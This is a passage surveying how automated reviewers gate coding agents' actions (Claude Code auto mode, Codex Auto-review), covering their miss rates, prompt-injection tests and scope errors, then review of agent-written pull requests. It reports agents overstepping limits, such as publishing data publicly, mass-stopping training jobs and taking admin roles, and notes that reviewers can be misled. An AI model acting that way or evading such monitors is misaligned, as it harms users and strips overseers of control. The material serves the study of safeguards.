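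How people configure their tools is better evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python", according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A harness that asks too often can therefore get less human review than one that asks rarely.

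### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action it receives. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, as do read-only tools, such as those for viewing and searching files. The harness also applies the user's own narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. It ignores very broad rules while auto mode is on because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

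The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Only flagged actions go on to the second stage, where the model reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage runs fairly rarely.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs. A persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and hostile text usually enters through tool outputs. A separate check scans the outputs for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any. However, the classifier also loses some useful facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the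 ID or invented it.

The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, skipping reviews, and changing other people's work. It then checks for an exception, such as installing a library the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. By default, the classifier treats little beyond the current project as trusted, but Anthropic lets organisations add their own repositories, storage and domains so that auto mode stops blocking routine internal work.

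Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. The second agent sees the first agent's instructions as a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results come back, in case something the second agent read has redirected it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

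By August, Anthropic had started giving the classifier the repository's current state before commands that could discard unsaved work, as well as information about whether code is going to a public or private destination. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. One of these is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

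Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

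In all three cases, Claude then either found a safer way or checked with the user. The company selected these successes, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox, and its automated reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, and some uses of connected services.

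The reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only job is to review actions. It receives a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool outputs, which Anthropic's classifier does not get. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It is meant to block actions that leak private data, search for credentials, weaken security in a lasting way, or cause destruction that may be irreversible.

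After a denial, the agent receives the reason and must either find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and a single retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and may still refuse it if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

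Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The reviewer received 720 requests and approved 713, or 99%. Its seven denials were 0.07% of all actions. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200. These proportions depend on the sandbox settings and the type of work.

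This example measures convenience. It can't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or any of the seven denied ones were harmless.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

False-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

False-negative rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

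A reviewer's false-negative and false-positive rates mean little without each other, since a reviewer that blocked every action would have a false-negative rate of zero and be useless. In March 2026, Anthropic published both rates for auto mode, along with results for the first stage alone.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
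|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier might do better or worse on overeager actions that nobody noticed.

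In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

Dangerous actions are rare, so even with a low false-positive rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, auto mode would stop about eight of them, miss two, and block about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable because after a false alarm, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt, without interrupting the user.

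OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection in three categories of attack. That rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they consider most of those misses not serious. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Users may have approved some dangerous actions, so the remaining 0.9% is not exactly a false-positive rate.

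OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, and there is no reason to think they were equally difficult. The 9.7% and 17% figures therefore don't show that Codex has the better reviewer.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

A miss rate of 17% may still be better than a person's. For the experiment Anthropic published in August, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

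| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, but testers who click quickly would also make up more of the group that reached 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

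Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product while preparing to make it the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete their company's database has much more reason to stop and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

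The choice of commands may have favoured auto mode too. A clearly dangerous command is easier for a classifier to judge than an action whose acceptability depends on what the user meant, and auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes in March on actions of that second kind. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands auto mode or the developers refused. The gap is so large that auto mode would probably still catch more commands like these than inattentive developers would. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, and the experiment provides little evidence about developers who read every prompt carefully.

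Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison has the advantage over the experiment of covering real projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often a typical session causes harm.

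Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each set-up. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this resistance came from the Claude models themselves, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode. Auto-review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published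 the results.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

The least favourable results come from a later, independent test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The tasks come from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each request unclear. An answer key lists what the agent may change.

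In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

During these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of them could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

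Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so a reviewer had no way to enforce it. A reviewer could still refuse a destructive action when the user's permission is unclear, as Anthropic instructs its classifier to do, but the results suggest that it often doesn't, at least for requests like these.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits. For example, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to a user named alex and are part of the login component. The reviewers judged the same actions again, with and without the sentence.

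| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: before / after | Authorised actions blocked: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a reviewer more or less cautious usually reduces one kind and increases the other. The "before" figures differ slightly from those in the original runs because the reviewers sometimes judge the same action differently. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

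A sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more. When all three repeated the full set of tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what most users would write. But the result is still a good reason to say in the request whose files, which environment and which part of the system the agent may touch.

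Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 with the default model, even though OpenAI had reported that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging what users intended. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked many authorised actions.

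Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool output. In tests with nine models, reviewers that knew the limits approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the tool outputs and 4% with them. This is a substantial drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs. Yang and colleagues did not put hostile text in what the reviewers read, so they could not measure how much protection withholding the outputs provides.

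Codex's reviewer, which rates an action's authorisation and risk separately, had a different weakness. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It usually included small or reversible effects among its reasons. A team that wants its limits enforced regardless of risk would have to say so explicitly in the reviewer's policy, and may still get some approvals it doesn't want.

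### Setting rules in advance

Users can also decide beforehand which kinds of action to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with the other two approaches. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

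Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time deciding |
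|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, they were significantly weaker than approving every action, but not significantly weaker than the model's review. The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They usually approved the action when asked, and personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups.

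The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Many problems can therefore still get through even if a reviewer detects every one and asks a person to decide. Claude Code and Codex avoid some of these approvals by returning a denial to the agent first, so the user is often never asked.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call overreach once the user has agreed. Yan measured whether the original task required an action, not whether the user would welcome it. The participants also had nothing real at stake and were not developers. A developer's rule about one specific command is much narrower than a rule about "deleting things", so "never" may be easier to choose. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled anything in advance, so the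 study is better evidence about "ask" than about advance rules in general.

Yan's participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may do much better when prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, each with a description in plain language.

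In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Codex. They looked for three qualities in the proposals: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

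The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or using an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, for example, the "Needs approval" setting did not always trigger a request, and Claude once created an email draft without asking. Codex was more open about its reviewer, which had a separate setting that was off by default, but users could only turn it on or off for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner tested these products in May and June 2026, and some of these details may have changed since.

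### Auto mode as the default

Claude Code's defaults have changed quickly. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24 and made it generally available on July 10 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. Users and administrators can choose a different default, but a repository cannot switch auto mode on through its own settings file. Yang and colleagues tested a version newer than 2.1.283, so their results apply to a reviewer that many people now use without having chosen it.

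Both companies warn that their reviewers leave some risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company does not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do harm there. Such a model could also make a request that only looked innocent.

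OpenAI advises teams that get too many approval requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding one folder or permitting one exact test command, before they make the reviewer more lenient. A team could then keep human approval for a short list of actions, such as changes to the production database. If approval fatigue comes mainly from the number of prompts, people would probably pay more attention to the few that remain, but none of these studies tested this.

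## Reviewing the finished code and recording who wrote it

Once the agent has finished, the team has to decide whether to keep its code. People and tools have several chances to find errors in a pull request before the team merges it. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a useful example because GitHub publishes the rules for each step.

### From draft to merge

If a developer assigns the invoice download to Copilot, GitHub by default runs four checks on the new code before the agent completes the pull request. CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, looks for security flaws, and secret scanning looks for keys and tokens left in the code. A dependency check compares newly added libraries with a database of malicious packages and known flaws. Copilot code review, a separate product, then uses a language model to comment on the change. The agent tries to fix what the checks find, and its session log records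 the results.

The pull request starts as a draft, and the project's test jobs are held until a person releases them. Copilot can't mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so people have to do that too.

The table gives examples of what each check might catch or miss in the invoice task.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | The download returns the wrong file | A customer can fetch someone else's invoice, if no test tries it |
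| Static analysis | The code joins a customer's text to a database command | The code never checks who owns the invoice |
| Secret scanning | An access token in a standard format | A password that looks like ordinary text |
| Dependency check | A PDF library with a known critical flaw | A library with a flaw nobody has reported yet |
| Model review | The code doesn't do what the description promises | A flaw that depends on files outside the change |
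| Human review | Accountants have lost access they need | A small error in a very long change |

GitHub's dependency check reports only malware and flaws rated high or critical, so a library with a known medium-severity flaw can pass. Teams can also turn off individual checks.

GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot code review, its model reviewer, may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that don't exist. The tool can also suggest an insecure fix, which a developer can apply with a couple of clicks, adding more model-written code that somebody should check. GitHub tells users to supplement the tool with careful human review.

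### Why the requester cannot approve

GitHub does not let the developer who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it. Many teams require approval from someone other than the author, and the author here is technically the agent. Without GitHub's rule, the developer could give that approval, and the change could reach the shared code after only one person had seen it.

That person would also be likely to miss some mistakes. A developer who forgot to specify that customers may see only their own invoices will probably not think of it when reviewing the code either. A colleague new to the code is more likely to ask who can open the invoices.

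The rule works only if the repository requires approvals, and it doesn't ensure that the colleague reads the code. An agent on a developer's own computer usually submits work under the developer's name. When it does, GitHub's ordinary ban on approving one's own pull request has the same effect.

### How well model reviewers find security flaws

An automated reviewer can block a dangerous change for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a pull request that let a user specify any saved run of a program. The existing code that looked up the run did not check whether it belonged to the user's project, so a user could reach another project's data. The reviewer blocked the change but flagged only how the page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that would have left the real flaw in place.

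To measure this problem, Chen and colleagues collected 89 pull requests with a known flaw and 50 harmless ones. For each flawed request, they wrote down beforehand which flaw a reviewer should find and what evidence would establish it. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 of the flawed requests. PRGuard collects related code from the repository, proposes possible flaws, and tests each one against the code in a separate step. The figures below are for PRGuard running a DeepSeek model.

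| Result | CodeRabbit | PRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the change | 24 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Named the actual flaw | 16 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Named the actual flaw when a necessary check was missing | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

In a third of the changes it blocked, CodeRabbit did not identify the flaw that made the change unsafe. It named 16 of the 24 flaws that a reviewer could confirm from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required looking at other files. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of the cases and found none of the target flaws in them.

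The comparison between the two reviewers is biased toward PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard, with a different model, discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. PRGuard with DeepSeek named ten of those 12, and CodeRabbit named four. Each named 12 of the other 19, so PRGuard's whole lead comes from flaws its earlier run discovered. Those flaws also account for six of CodeRabbit's eight misdirected blocks, so its usual rate of wrong reasons may be lower than a third.

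Missing checks were also harder to catch elsewhere in the benchmark. In 37 pull requests, the change visibly removed a protection, and PRGuard identified the flaw every time with either of the two models Chen and colleagues tried. In seven others, the change left out a protection it should have added, and PRGuard identified the flaw in only three. Seven is a small sample, but the invoice download also lacks a protection it should have, as did much of the agent-written code described earlier.

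PRGuard also blocked four or five of the 50 harmless changes, depending on the model. At that rate, a team with 100 sound pull requests a week would get eight to ten false alarms. That may be worth the trouble, since PRGuard found 12 previously undisclosed flaws in five production projects, all confirmed with a working demonstration. Agents also often recognise flaws in their own code when asked, so even a second review by the same model can help.

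### Security-related pull requests in real projects

Several studies of agents' real pull requests use the same dataset, AIDev. Its curated subset has 33,596 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 2,807 fairly popular GitHub projects. The pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so the agents ran much older models than those in the autumn 2026 benchmarks. The results are probably now better evidence of how people review code than of how well agents write it.

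Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the dataset for security terms and had a language model filter the results, which left 675 pull requests. Projects had merged 52.4% of these and closed 32.4% without merging them, and the rest were still open. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used other search terms, checked the matches by hand and found 1,293. Excluding open pull requests, they report that projects merged 61.5%. The same calculation on Rabbi and colleagues' figures gives 61.8%. This agreement is expected because both studies draw on the same data.

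Siddiq and colleagues also looked at human-written pull requests from some of the same projects.

| Pull requests | Merged, of those closed | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| Humans, security-related | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| Humans, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Security-related pull requests from agents also drew more comments than agents' other work, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers scrutinise agents' security work more closely. That may be true, but their breakdown shows that other factors explain most of the gap in merge rates. When they grouped pull requests by description length, a rough measure of size, the gap disappeared for those with short and medium descriptions. Among those with long descriptions, projects merged 53.4% of security-related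 pull requests and 60.2% of the others.

The mix of agents also affects the overall 15.8-point gap. Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of all the pull requests but relatively few of the security-related ones, and projects merged its work quickly and often. For most individual agents, the gap is much smaller. It was 3.7 points for Devin and 5.9 for Copilot, and projects merged Codex's and Cursor's security work slightly more often than their other work. Only Claude Code had a gap of 15 points, and it contributed fewer than 70 security-related pull requests. The comparison with human authors does not adjust for such differences, so it is weak evidence that reviewers hold agents to a stricter standard.

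### Flaws that reviewers merged

Rabbi and colleagues scanned each project before and after its pull request with Semgrep, another static-analysis tool. The agent's change introduced at least one new warning in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), even though the work was supposed to concern security. Semgrep gave 853 warnings in total, of which 36.2% were for slow regular expressions, 13.0% for operating-system command injection, and 10.3% for access to files outside the intended folder.

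These percentages are weak evidence of what a typical agent gets wrong, because a few pull requests, including one with 109 warnings, produced a large share of the total. Only 15 rejected Copilot pull requests had any warnings, but they accounted for 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions.

Counting pull requests is more informative. In Rabbi and colleagues' per-agent figures, Semgrep flagged about 14% of the merged pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones. If reviewers had been filtering out this kind of flaw, Semgrep should have flagged a clearly lower share of the merged group. Some warnings were surely false alarms, and reviewers may have checked and dismissed them. But 51 merged pull requests carried a new warning that a free scanner could have shown the reviewer.

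The reasons for rejection are consistent with this. Rabbi and colleagues read the discussion of all 219 rejected pull requests and sorted them into 14 categories. The largest group, 38.8%, had no explanation. Another 12.3% were closed after a period of inactivity, often automatically. Bugs or broken compatibility accounted for 10.5%, poor design for 5.9%, missing or failing tests for 4.1% and code style for 3.7%. Someone openly objected to AI-written code in only 1.8%. There is no category for security flaws, though the bugs may include a few.

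Agents' pull requests had about half the odds of being merged when they included test code. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the tests were poor. Agents may instead add tests mostly to bigger and more contentious changes, which reviewers reject more often.

### Merged or closed without discussion

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, found that 69.8% of agents' pull requests to popular Python projects in the AIDev dataset had no comments. With no discussion to study, they examined the code in the 4,762 of these that projects had merged or closed, looking for a difference that might explain the decision.

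Hasan and colleagues conclude that none of their security and quality measures explains why projects accepted some changes and refused others. The number of Semgrep warnings in the project stayed the same in 98.5% of cases. Code complexity rose in 36.9% and fell in 3.2%, while other quality warnings increased in 30.6% and decreased in 9.7%.

For quality warnings, that conclusion seems too strong. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the other agents' figures come from small samples. Among Codex's pull requests, quality warnings increased in 46.6% of the rejected ones and 29.8% of the accepted ones. This difference can't predict individual decisions, but it suggests that some people did judge the code without writing anything down. Projects accepted 95.7% of these Codex pull requests. In many cases, the developer who merged the change may also have requested it and watched the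 agent work.

Whether a change is merged seems to depend more on who submits it than on what it contains. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) statistically analyzed 40,214 AIDev pull requests in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome for both human and agent work. Rabbi and colleagues also found that a requester's past success strongly predicted a merge. A good record is a reasonable basis for trusting code the person wrote, but a weaker one for trusting an agent's code, because it doesn't show how carefully the person checks an agent's work.

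### Human review under volume

Reviewers have far more to read than they did a year ago. According to GitHub figures quoted by Chen and colleagues, monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026, and developers were merging nearly 130 million pull requests a month.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examines how much feedback AI-assisted changes receive. It separates the AIDev pull requests that an agent's own account opened from those that a person submitted with an agent's help, and adds 174,567 human-only pull requests from the same projects and period. The table covers merged changes from people who had no earlier code in the project.

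| Merged changes from people new to the code | With an agent | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Average comments | 0.18 | 2.99 |
| Average reviews | 0.15 | 5.52 |
| Average time to merge | 4 hours | 3.7 days |
| No visible feedback from another person | 87% | 23% |

Gao and colleagues say in their summary that about 80% of these newcomers' AI-assisted changes were merged without explicit review, but their detailed counts give 87% for newcomers and 79% for all AI-assisted changes. Either way, newcomers got the least feedback on AI-assisted changes. They get the most on human-only changes, which makes sense because they know the project least.

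This does not prove that projects accept strangers' AI code without scrutiny. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of these changes were small and easy. They also measured earlier contributions just before a project's first AI-assisted pull request, so the founder of a project that used agents from the start could count as a newcomer. Siddiq and colleagues report that one repository supplied 8,913 of the dataset's pull requests, so that project's habits could strongly influence the averages.

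When agents' own accounts opened the pull requests, by contrast, only 1.3% closed without a comment or review from a person, and projects merged only 55.3%. Part of the difference comes from how Gao and colleagues counted feedback. A comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as outside feedback if Copilot opened the pull request, but if that developer submits the agent's work personally, any check they made beforehand isn't recorded. The figures therefore show how often a second account responded, and don't show whether a developer working alone checked the work carefully.

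Much of the feedback on agents' work comes from other AI tools. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, and 57.6% of those were reviewed only by AI tools. People took part in reviewing the other 42%, so roughly 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a visible human review. Among human-written pull requests with a review, the share reviewed only by AI tools was only slightly lower, at 52.9%.

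Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written pull requests. Such instructions are useful, but a reviewer who gives them becomes partly responsible for the change and is no longer entirely independent.

### Reading code labelled as AI-written

Believing that AI wrote a piece of code seems to make people spend longer reviewing it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while each reviewed four short Python files. Human developers had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the result.

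Participants looked longer at passages with the label. The increase was about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage, about five seconds (33%) for a six-line one, and negligible for the shortest passages. However, the length of their eye movements did not change. Shorter movements usually mean closer, line-by-line reading, so participants spent more time without reading in more detail, although some said they had been more thorough.

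Expectations also affected what people looked for. Twelve participants applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those with more trust in AI focused on style and consistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. A reviewer in the first group could easily overlook a missing permission check.

Khojah and colleagues had inserted faults into the files but did not score how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite earlier research in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, which is weak evidence that it did. The files averaged 77 lines and came without tests. Participants had up to ten minutes for each file and no long queue of other reviews waiting.

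The labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it to understand the code or to check that it did what the prompt asked. Pull requests could include the prompt for the same reason. But a reviewer who relies on the prompt too much will miss what it leaves out, and the problem in the invoice example is an omission from the prompt.

The standards people describe sound stricter than the merge data suggest. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing the automated checks, a person to answer questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, reviewers have to do the explaining and testing themselves, a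 burden that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

These conditions come from questionnaire responses, and the silent merges suggest that many projects don't insist on them. But the responses and the merges mostly concern different situations. A volunteer who receives a stranger's pull request has good reason to ask for all this, whereas a developer merging their own agent's work may feel they already know the answers.

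### Signatures, labels and logs

If a flaw turns up months later, the team will want to know who asked for the code and what the agent did. GitHub records this in several places. Each commit by its cloud agent names Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author. GitHub also signs the commits, which shows that they came from Copilot and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether the code is good.

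The commit message links to the log of the agent's session, where a reviewer can see, for example, that the agent tried three approaches before settling on one or read a file it had no reason to open. Administrators can also see the session logs and a separate audit record. These records are more reliable than the editable authorship credits that tools on a developer's own computer add.

Logs can also help explain a security alert. Ordinary security software can report that a program started or a file changed, but it can't show what the user asked for. OpenAI exports Codex's logs to the systems its security staff use. These logs can include the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, the results of the agent's tools, its use of outside services, and network connections that the proxy allowed or blocked.

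When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent that sorts alerts reads the Codex logs to find the original request and what followed, then passes its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs a full investigation. If Codex had read a password file, for instance, the logs might show that the user had asked it to replace an expired password, or that Codex had looked for a password after a login failed.

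OpenAI has not published how often this catches a real problem or how often the sorting agent is wrong. The logs can also be a risk, because a prompt or a tool's output may contain a password or customer data. A company has to start collecting logs before anything goes wrong, restrict who can read them, and decide how long to store them.

### Rules about responsibility

The Linux kernel's policy on AI coding assistants settles who is responsible for the code, which a label or log does not. Only people may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The person who signs must also review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

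GitHub's labels put the agent first, while the kernel's put the person first. GitHub's order makes it easy to find agent-written code later, but the kernel's makes it clearer whom to contact when that code breaks and keeps contributors from blaming the tool.

Hora and Robbes reviewed the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A few projects refuse all AI-generated code because of concerns about its origin, its quality or who is accountable for it.

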